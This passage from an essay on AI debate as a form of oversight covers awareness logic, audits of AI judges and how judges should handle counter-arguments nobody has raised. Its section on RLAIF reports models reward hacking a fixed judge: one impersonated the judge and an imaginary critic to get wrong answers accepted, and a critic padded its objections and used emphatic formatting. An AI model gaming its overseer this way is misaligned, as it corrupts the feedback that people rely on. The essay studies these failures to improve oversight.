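The result therefore leaves the logic's account of defence largely untested. In the three successful pairings, the judges' macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's, so the simple rule "accept the answer unless the critic objects" might predict the verdicts as well as the whole logic, and a modeller could easily be misled by a good fit. Distinguishing the rule from the logic requires debates in which the critic raises a plausible but mistaken objection and the proposer answers it properly.

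### Training against a judge that never changes

The debaters in these experiments did not learn from the verdicts, but debaters that do can discover what sways the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that did not change during training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking is learning to win that reward without doing the task well.

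In the debate condition, the model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the rest. In single-player training, Alice faced the judge alone. The researchers also trained a model using the true answers, to show how much improvement was possible.

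| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Single player, AI judge | 72.6% |
| Debate, AI judge | 74.7% |
| Single player, true answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2.1 points, or about 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between single-player training and training on the true answers. More importantly, the single player's accuracy peaked and then fell later in training as the judge's verdicts became less accurate, whereas accuracy under debate held up. Without true answers, developers would not know when to stop single-player training.

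Alice's most common trick in single-player training was to write passages in the voice of the judge or of Bob. In one solution with a wrong answer, she had an imaginary Bob check her steps and find nothing wrong, and the judge accepted the solution. Like the people who treated a fruitless search as evidence, the judge may have taken an apparent absence of objections as a reason to believe the claim, although in this case no search had taken place.

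When the length of his visible critique wasn't limited, the real Bob wrote longer and longer ones, exploiting the judge's preference for length, and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore told him to keep within 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalised him for going over. Results were similar across the limits, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

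In awareness logic, the limit on Bob's space caps what he can add to the judge's awareness set, which suggests one way it helps. Alice had no chance to reply in the main experiment, so one mistaken objection could defeat a correct solution if the judge accepted it and thought of no answer. With unlimited space, Bob could keep raising objections until one worked. The researchers instead attribute the problem to the judge's preference for length, which would be a failure of the weighing assumption. The limit reduces the harm in either case, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

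The drawback of the 150-word limit is that some real errors take longer to explain. Bob could reason privately at any length, so he might find such an error but be unable to get it into the judge's awareness set. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same experiments, that the limit may keep out substantive criticism and let subtle flaws through. The limit also did not stop Bob from using tricks such as bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws.

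The judge's task limited how useful good criticism could be. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, regardless of how she reached it. If Bob exposed a bad step, he undercut her argument but didn't show that her answer was wrong, so the judge still had to work out the answer or guess.

Letting Alice reply to Bob brought no advantage with the ordinary judge, and a further experiment helps explain why. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, debate with a reply worked better than debate without one, which worked better than single-player training. Perhaps the reply helps only when the judge cannot work out Alice's defence on its own.

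### Judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, the same kind that had helped their human participants. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
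| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

GPT-5.2 improved, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though its decline could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Claude Sonnet 4 also had a statistically significant drop in accuracy in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The simplest explanation for the mixed results is that most of these judges already knew the facts. Debate can help by supplying information a judge lacks, which is little when the judge starts at 90% accuracy.

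For such judges, "no others" is false from the start. A modeller who put only the transcript in the judges' awareness sets would leave out the knowledge behind most of their correct answers.

Gemma's fall in accuracy to roughly the level of guessing has a natural explanation in the logic. The wrong debater's argument may have blocked an equally acceptable argument for the right answer, so the judge had no belief but still had to choose. Average accuracy alone can't confirm this, because a judge that confidently believed the wrong debater half the time would score the same.

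The researchers also used prompts to give judges a true or a false general belief about each topic. With the true belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% before the debates to 93.4% after them, but with the false belief it fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompts told judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if given strong enough reasons, so these figures may partly measure how each model balanced the two instructions. The fact that a prompt assigned a belief is not enough reason to model that belief as basic.

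### An audit for a particular judge

Before using debate on a new kind of task, Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge on a small sample with known answers, then reading some debates to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. These checks help predict whether debate will improve the verdicts. To test whether awareness logic describes the judge, one can also edit the transcripts. This is easy with AI judges, because a fresh copy has no memory of the version another copy read.

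The audit needs one decisive counter-argument, meaning one whose presence changes the belief that the logic assigns. In the code review, this could be the objection that the tests omit empty input. The preparation has four steps:

1. In separate sessions, ask the judge whether it believes the objection's premise and accepts its step. If it rejects either, the logic predicts that the objection will have no effect, so choose another.
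2. Decide in advance what verdict to expect when the logic assigns no belief. For example, the judge's instructions could say that a program fails unless there is a good reason to think it correct.
3. Collect several verdicts on each version, as Kenton and colleagues did with their eight votes.
4. Run the unedited transcript twice to see how much the verdicts vary by chance.

The tester then makes four kinds of edit.

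| Edit | What to do | What the logic predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Remove the objection and every speech that refers to it | The judge accepts the program |
| Insert | Add the objection, without a reply, to a debate that lacks it | The judge stops accepting the program |
| Reorder | Move the objection earlier or later | No change |
| Paraphrase | Keep the premise, step and conclusion but change the words | No change |

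Deleting the objection about empty input tests the "no others" claim. If the judge still rejects the program and its reasoning mentions empty input, the claim fails because the judge came up with the objection on its own. The claim also fails if the judge rejects the program over a different objection, such as the invented list bug. The tester should replace the deleted text with neutral prose of the same length, since blank space can itself lower performance.

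Inserting tests whether the judge considers the objection and gives it the right weight. Suppose the judge goes on accepting the program. Its reasoning may suggest why:

- It never mentions the objection. The judge has probably overlooked it, so the "all the arguments" part of the transcript assumption has failed. To confirm this, ask another copy to restate the objection before giving its verdict. If that changes the verdict, the first copy had probably overlooked it.
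- It answers the objection with a reply that nobody made. "No others" has failed.
- It accepts the objection, offers no reply and still relies on the tests. The weighing assumption has failed.
- It now denies the premise, although it accepted it in the separate session. Neither assumption need have failed, but the modeller has recorded the judge's beliefs wrongly or the debate has changed them.

Written reasoning is an incomplete guide to what a judge considered, so the pattern across many debates matters more than any single explanation.

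Two extra insertions help interpret the result. The first is an irrelevant objection of the same length, such as that the program's variable names are hard to read. If it loses the program as many votes as the real objection does, the judge is reacting to the presence of criticism rather than its content. The second is an objection with a false premise that the judge could check, such as that the tests omit negative numbers when they include them. A judge that looks at the tests should dismiss this objection, but one that takes the critic's word for it may reject a correct program.

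Reordering works only where the speeches still make sense when swapped. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that judging favoured the second debater when the debaters spoke in turn. They could not simply swap those speeches, because each second speech answered the first, but they could swap speeches in debates where both sides wrote at the same time. If moving the objection changes the verdict, the judge may have overlooked it in one position or weighed it differently in each. Asking the judge for a restatement first helps separate these possibilities.

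One version of the paraphrased argument could use capitals and emphatic language, and the other could be plain. Someone who hasn't seen the verdicts should confirm that both make the same argument. This check matters because Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel's logic can treat two equivalent sentences as different, so it predicts no change in the verdict only if the modeller codes both wordings as the same sentence. If the judge understands both versions but only the emphatic one changes its verdict, the weighing assumption has failed.

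A tester should repeat all this with many objections and include some debates in which the proposer has a good reply, to test whether a defence restores the claim. The tester should also run a new audit after any change to the judge or its prompt. When Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's prompt, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 in consultancy rose by 8.2 points, but the gpt-oss judge's macro-F1 fell in every format they tried.

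## Allowing for counter-arguments that nobody has raised

A code reviewer can finish reading a debate suspecting that an expert would have found something wrong with the program, without knowing what. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel's logic cannot represent this suspicion, because its awareness set holds only arguments that the judge can identify. The reviewer also can't account for the missing objection by giving it its own probability. That would require knowing which possibilities they were leaving out, as *Unintended Consequences* (2026) observes about people learning what causes what.

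### Believing that something is missing

Suppose a judge has never thought of some sentence q. In the vocabulary version of awareness logic, the judge cannot correctly believe "I am unaware of q", because having that belief would require being aware of q. Halpern and Rêgo avoid the problem with a formula that mentions no particular sentence:

X(∃x ¬Ax)

Here ∃ means "there is" and x stands for a sentence. As before, A means that the judge is aware of something, and X means that the judge explicitly believes it. The formula means that the judge explicitly believes there is some sentence they are unaware of.

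Halpern and Rêgo's example is a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist has thought of things that could help the patient, but could not name one. A debate judge may believe something similar about the opponent. With J for the judge and O for the opponent, the formula is

X_J(∃x (A_O x ∧ ¬A_J x)),

where ∧ means "and". A judge who suspects the opponent of holding something back is in this position. Moving ∃x to the front would change the meaning, because there would then have to be one particular sentence that the judge believed the opponent was aware of and they were not.

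In the vocabulary version, the sentence ∃x ¬Ax contains no atomic sentences, so every judge is automatically aware of it. Halpern and Rêgo find this unreasonable for many purposes and suggest a weaker condition on awareness. This condition suits real judges better, since many people seem to need reminding to think about the side they haven't heard.

Under the usual assumptions of this logic, a judge can be certain that something is missing or that nothing is, but cannot be unsure, which is a flaw that matters for debate. The judge's awareness set and the stock of sentences that exist are both the same in every situation the judge regards as possible, so "I am aware of everything" is true in all of those situations or in none. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) lets the stock of sentences vary between situations. An unsure judge then regards two kinds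 of situation as possible, one where the stock contains only sentences the judge is aware of and one where it contains something more. The extra sentence is only a label, and replacing it with another doesn't change the judge's beliefs.

Introspection will not settle the judge's uncertainty. *Knowing that you do not know everything* (Rathke, 2026) gives a short proof about a reasoner who knows only truths and knows whatever follows from what they know. Let Ω be the set of all situations, KΩ the situations that the reasoner's knowledge covers, and ¬KΩ the rest, where the reasoner lacks some knowledge.

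1. If the reasoner knows that they are in ¬KΩ, they really are in ¬KΩ, because what they know is true.
2. ¬KΩ is part of Ω, so a reasoner who knows that they are in ¬KΩ also knows Ω, which puts them in KΩ.
3. No situation is in both, so the reasoner never knows that they lack something.

Someone who has just learned of an objection they missed knows that their earlier view was incomplete, but still can't tell whether their current view is. This result doesn't apply to the family doctor, because Halpern and Rêgo treat awareness separately from knowledge. The doctor also has outside evidence, namely that oncologists exist. A judge who wants to know whether an objection is missing should likewise look at the debaters and their record.

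### From missing sentences to missing arguments

Halpern and Rêgo's variables stand for sentences, and the following adaptation to arguments is new. Suppose the full argument set can vary between situations, and the reviewer is aware only of argument a, which says that the program is presumably correct because it passes its tests. In one situation, the full set contains only a. In another, it also contains u, a label for an unanswered argument that defeats a. The sentence "There is an argument I am unaware of that defeats a" is true only in the second situation. A reviewer who considers both situations possible neither believes nor disbelieves that sentence, which is a fair description of a vague suspicion.

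The suspicion has no effect on the reviewer's belief in the program, because the calculation of accepted arguments still uses only the awareness set. Even a reviewer who was certain that an unseen objection defeated a would go on believing that the program was correct because of a. To avoid this, the modeller can turn the suspicion into an ordinary argument:

g = ⟨⟨M⟩ ⇒ ¬r₁⟩

Here M is "there is probably an unseen objection to a", and r₁ still names the step from passing the tests to being correct. A reviewer who believes M and accepts the step in g stops believing that the program is correct.

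This works if M rests on something specific, such as the opponent never having seen the source code. If M means only that someone might someday think of a counter-argument, it applies equally to every defeasible step, including the one in g. The reviewer can then doubt g, doubt that doubt, and so on. The program's defender loses if the reviewer considers one doubt, but wins again if the reviewer considers two. If the series is endless, the reviewer accepts nothing. Suspicions also vary in strength, and this logic cannot represent degrees.

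### What an opponent's silence is worth

Suppose instead that the reviewer starts with a probability of 0.6 that the program is correct. If it is wrong, the opponent finds a decisive objection with probability q. If it is right, no such objection appears. When the opponent says nothing, Bayes' rule gives

P(correct | silence) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4(1 − q)).

The result is 0.88 for an opponent who catches 80% of wrong programs but only 0.63 for one who catches 10%, so in the second case the reviewer has learned almost nothing from the silence. The value of q depends on the opponent's incentives, access and skill, and one way to measure it is to plant errors. A reviewer who thinks these two opponents are equally likely can use the average q of 0.45, which gives 0.73.

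The calculation so far assumes that nobody ever raises a convincing objection to a correct program, but opponents have every reason to try. Let f be the probability that the opponent raises a false objection that convinces the judge when the program is correct. Then

P(correct | silence) = 0.6(1 − f) / (0.6(1 − f) + 0.4(1 − q))

P(correct | objection) = 0.6f / (0.6f + 0.4q).

| q: objects to a wrong program | f: objects to a correct one | Probability correct after silence | Probability correct after an objection |
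|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

False objections weaken the evidence from an objection more than the evidence from silence. In the second row, a program still has a better than one in three chance of being correct after an objection that would have ruled it out if the opponent never made false ones. The opponent in the third row nearly always finds something plausible to say, so its objections are very weak evidence. Silence supports a claim only when q is greater than f. In the last row, the opponent objects to correct programs more often than to wrong ones, so silence counts slightly against the program.

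A judge who can check objections, or a defender who can answer them, lowers f. In practice, f can be quite low. Where debate helped in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics rarely attacked correct answers.

### When the unforeseen argument arrives late

The formula covers objections that nobody raises. Sometimes, though, a debater raises an objection late in the debate that introduces a possibility the judge had not considered at all. Suppose the reviewer has thought of two possible faults in the program, one with very large inputs and one with accented letters, and assumes that it has at most one fault. They give "correct" a probability of 0.6, the fault with large inputs 0.3 and the fault with accented letters 0.1. In the last speech, the opponent raises the possibility of a fault with empty input.

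Ordinary Bayesian learning rules possibilities out and scales up the rest in proportion. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose doing the opposite when possibilities appear. The old possibilities give up probability in proportion, so their relative odds stay the same:

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B),

where P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it. They derive this from assumptions about choice, chiefly that a discovery does not change a person's preferences between options that differ only in the old possibilities. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility gets. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't supply anyone's starting probabilities either.

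Suppose the reviewer gives the fault with empty input a probability of 0.2. The other probabilities could still change in several ways:

| Possibility | Before | Old odds kept | New fault split off from "correct" | Testers now look careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Fault with large inputs | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Fault with accented letters | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
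| Fault with empty input | not considered | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The "old odds kept" column treats the new fault as an addition to the list of possibilities. But the reviewer may realise that by "correct" they had only meant "right on every input I have thought of". The new fault then splits that old possibility in two and takes its probability only from it. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, call the first kind of change expansion and the second refinement. Both columns satisfy reverse Bayesianism, given their different readings of "correct", but they give different probabilities that the program is correct. This difference illustrates why it matters to follow Roussos (2024), who argues in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that one has to work out how the possibilities have changed before asking how to spread belief over them.

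Steele and Stefánsson's main objection is that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, your partner claims to be working late, but you see them enter your best friend's house and conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which you had not thought of. This rightly makes an affair less likely compared with a warm friendship, although you had already considered both of those explanations.

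The "careless" column applies this to the code review. Testers who forgot empty input may have been careless elsewhere, so both old faults become more likely relative to "correct". They do so by the same factor, so the odds between them stay at three to one. Steele and Stefánsson suggest keeping reverse Bayesianism for pairs like this, where the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison.

A defender of reverse Bayesianism can say that the reviewer first became aware of empty input, with the old odds intact, and then learned something about the testers. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc, since nothing in their examples prompts the second step. In a debate something usually does prompt it. Here, the reviewer can see that the tests omit empty input, and also learns that the opponent chose to point this out. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) offers a rule of this kind, which adds a step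 of ordinary updating to reverse Bayesianism.

*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that in strategic settings, one party may make another aware of something for its own purposes. An opponent who waits until the last speech to mention empty input may have only just thought of it, or may know that the defender has a good answer and no turn left to give it. If the judge suspects the latter, 0.2 is too high.

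Other counterexamples do not depend on evidence. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, discusses one by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are staying with Bob, a tenant, and hear singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so "a tenant" is also as likely as "the landlord". Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If "Bob" and "a tenant" must both stay as likely as "the landlord", they must stay as likely as each other, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. A reviewer who had thought of only one possible bug, and then realised there might be another, would have the same trouble with "there is a bug" and "there is that bug".

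Pettigrew also has a counterexample to a version of the rule restricted to the most specific possibilities on the old list. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's politics and give "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" a probability of one third each. You then learn that there are two different kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give each of the four views a quarter, which makes "liberal" twice as likely as "conservative". In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction saves the rule, and Pettigrew concludes that new awareness constrains belief much less than new evidence does. A model of a debate judge should therefore use reverse Bayesianism as a default and drop it when the late argument contains information about the old possibilities.

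If the late argument is decisive, the rule needs a different amendment. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to eliminate some of the old possibilities, as happens when the reviewer runs the program on empty input and sees it crash.

A late argument may also change how many further surprises the judge expects. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add an outcome meaning "none of the above" and give it a probability. That probability can fall after a discovery, as when explorers found new regions and left fewer to find. It can also rise, as when the discovery of DNA's structure raised new questions. Similarly, after learning that the testers forgot empty input, one reviewer may think they missed nothing else, while another may wonder what else they missed.

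Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can make sense of such catch-all possibilities, since nobody can survey everything they are meant to cover. The worry seems less serious in a debate over a definite claim. A reviewer can understand "The program is wrong, but not in any way I have thought of" well enough to bet on it, even if nobody could list the ways.

### What a suspicious judge can do

The drawbacks of the practical options are easiest to compare for a batch of 100 programs, 60 correct and 40 wrong, when opponents never raise false objections. The table covers only the programs that the first opponent does not object to.

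| What the judge does after silence | Opponent catches 80% of wrong programs | Opponent catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the plain rule that an unchallenged claim stands | Accepts 60 correct, 8 wrong | Accepts 60 correct, 36 wrong |
| Lowers confidence | Reports 88% for each of the 68 | Reports 63% for each of the 96 |
| Asks a second, independent critic of equal skill | Accepts 60 correct, about 2 wrong | Accepts 60 correct, about 32 wrong |
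| Withholds a verdict | Accepts none | Accepts none |

The plain rule takes no extra work to apply and is a sensible choice when opponents are good and mistakes do little harm. It also gives opponents a reason to be thorough, because they lose whenever they miss something. Its danger is that the 8 wrong programs and the 36 produce identical transcripts, so nobody notices when opponents get worse.

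Lowering confidence also takes little effort, but it helps only if somebody uses the judge's probability. A judge who only has to name a winner gives the same verdict at 63% as at 95%. Under the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used, however, a judge who reports 95% when 63% is right loses about 0.7 points on average, as much as the penalty for 14 extra rounds of debate.

A second critic plays the same role in debate as the family doctor's referral, and it helps only if it finds flaws the first one missed. Suppose the first critic catches 80% of wrong programs and neither critic objects. If the second is a copy that overlooks the same flaws, the probability that the program is correct stays at 0.88, whereas an independent critic with the same catch rate would raise it to 0.97. Developers should therefore prefer a critic with different training or different files. Weak critics are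 a poor substitute for a good one, since it takes about 15 independent critics that each catch 10% of wrong programs to match one that catches 80%.

Adding critics also adds false objections. If each critic has a 30% chance of raising a convincing false objection to a correct program, at least one of two independent critics will do so 51% of the time. How developers pay critics affects this risk. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) describes an auction for complex projects in which the buyer may compensate a bidder, even a losing one, for being the only one to first raise everything the participants have collectively thought of. A developer could similarly reward a critic for a point nobody else made. The reward should depend on whether the point holds up after a reply, so that it doesn't encourage false objections.

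Withholding a verdict avoids every wrong acceptance but leaves 60 correct programs unused. If L is the loss from accepting a wrong program and G is the loss from holding back a correct one, the judge should accept only when the probability of correctness exceeds L / (L + G). When L is four times G, the threshold is 0.8, so the judge accepts after silence from the strong opponent and withholds after silence from the weak one. In training, withholding also gives an opponent a reason to look incompetent if it escapes defeat whenever the judge doubts its competence.

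All the cautious options risk letting vague doubt defeat every claim. There may be an objection nobody has thought of to almost any answer in a debate, and the same is true of the opposite answer. Those objections may also have replies nobody has thought of. If an opponent could win just by mentioning unseen objections, the result would no longer depend on which answer was right.

A judge can guard against this by asking what makes q lower for this claim than for others. One possible answer is that the opponent never saw the source code, and the judge can put a number on that or arrange for the opponent to see the code. "Nobody can think of everything" doesn't answer the question, because it applies equally to every claim and the measured value of q already allows for it. The opponent's own vague doubts should carry a risk of penalty, as in prover-estimator debate, where Bob has to put numbers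 on his doubts and can lose reward if they are inconsistent.
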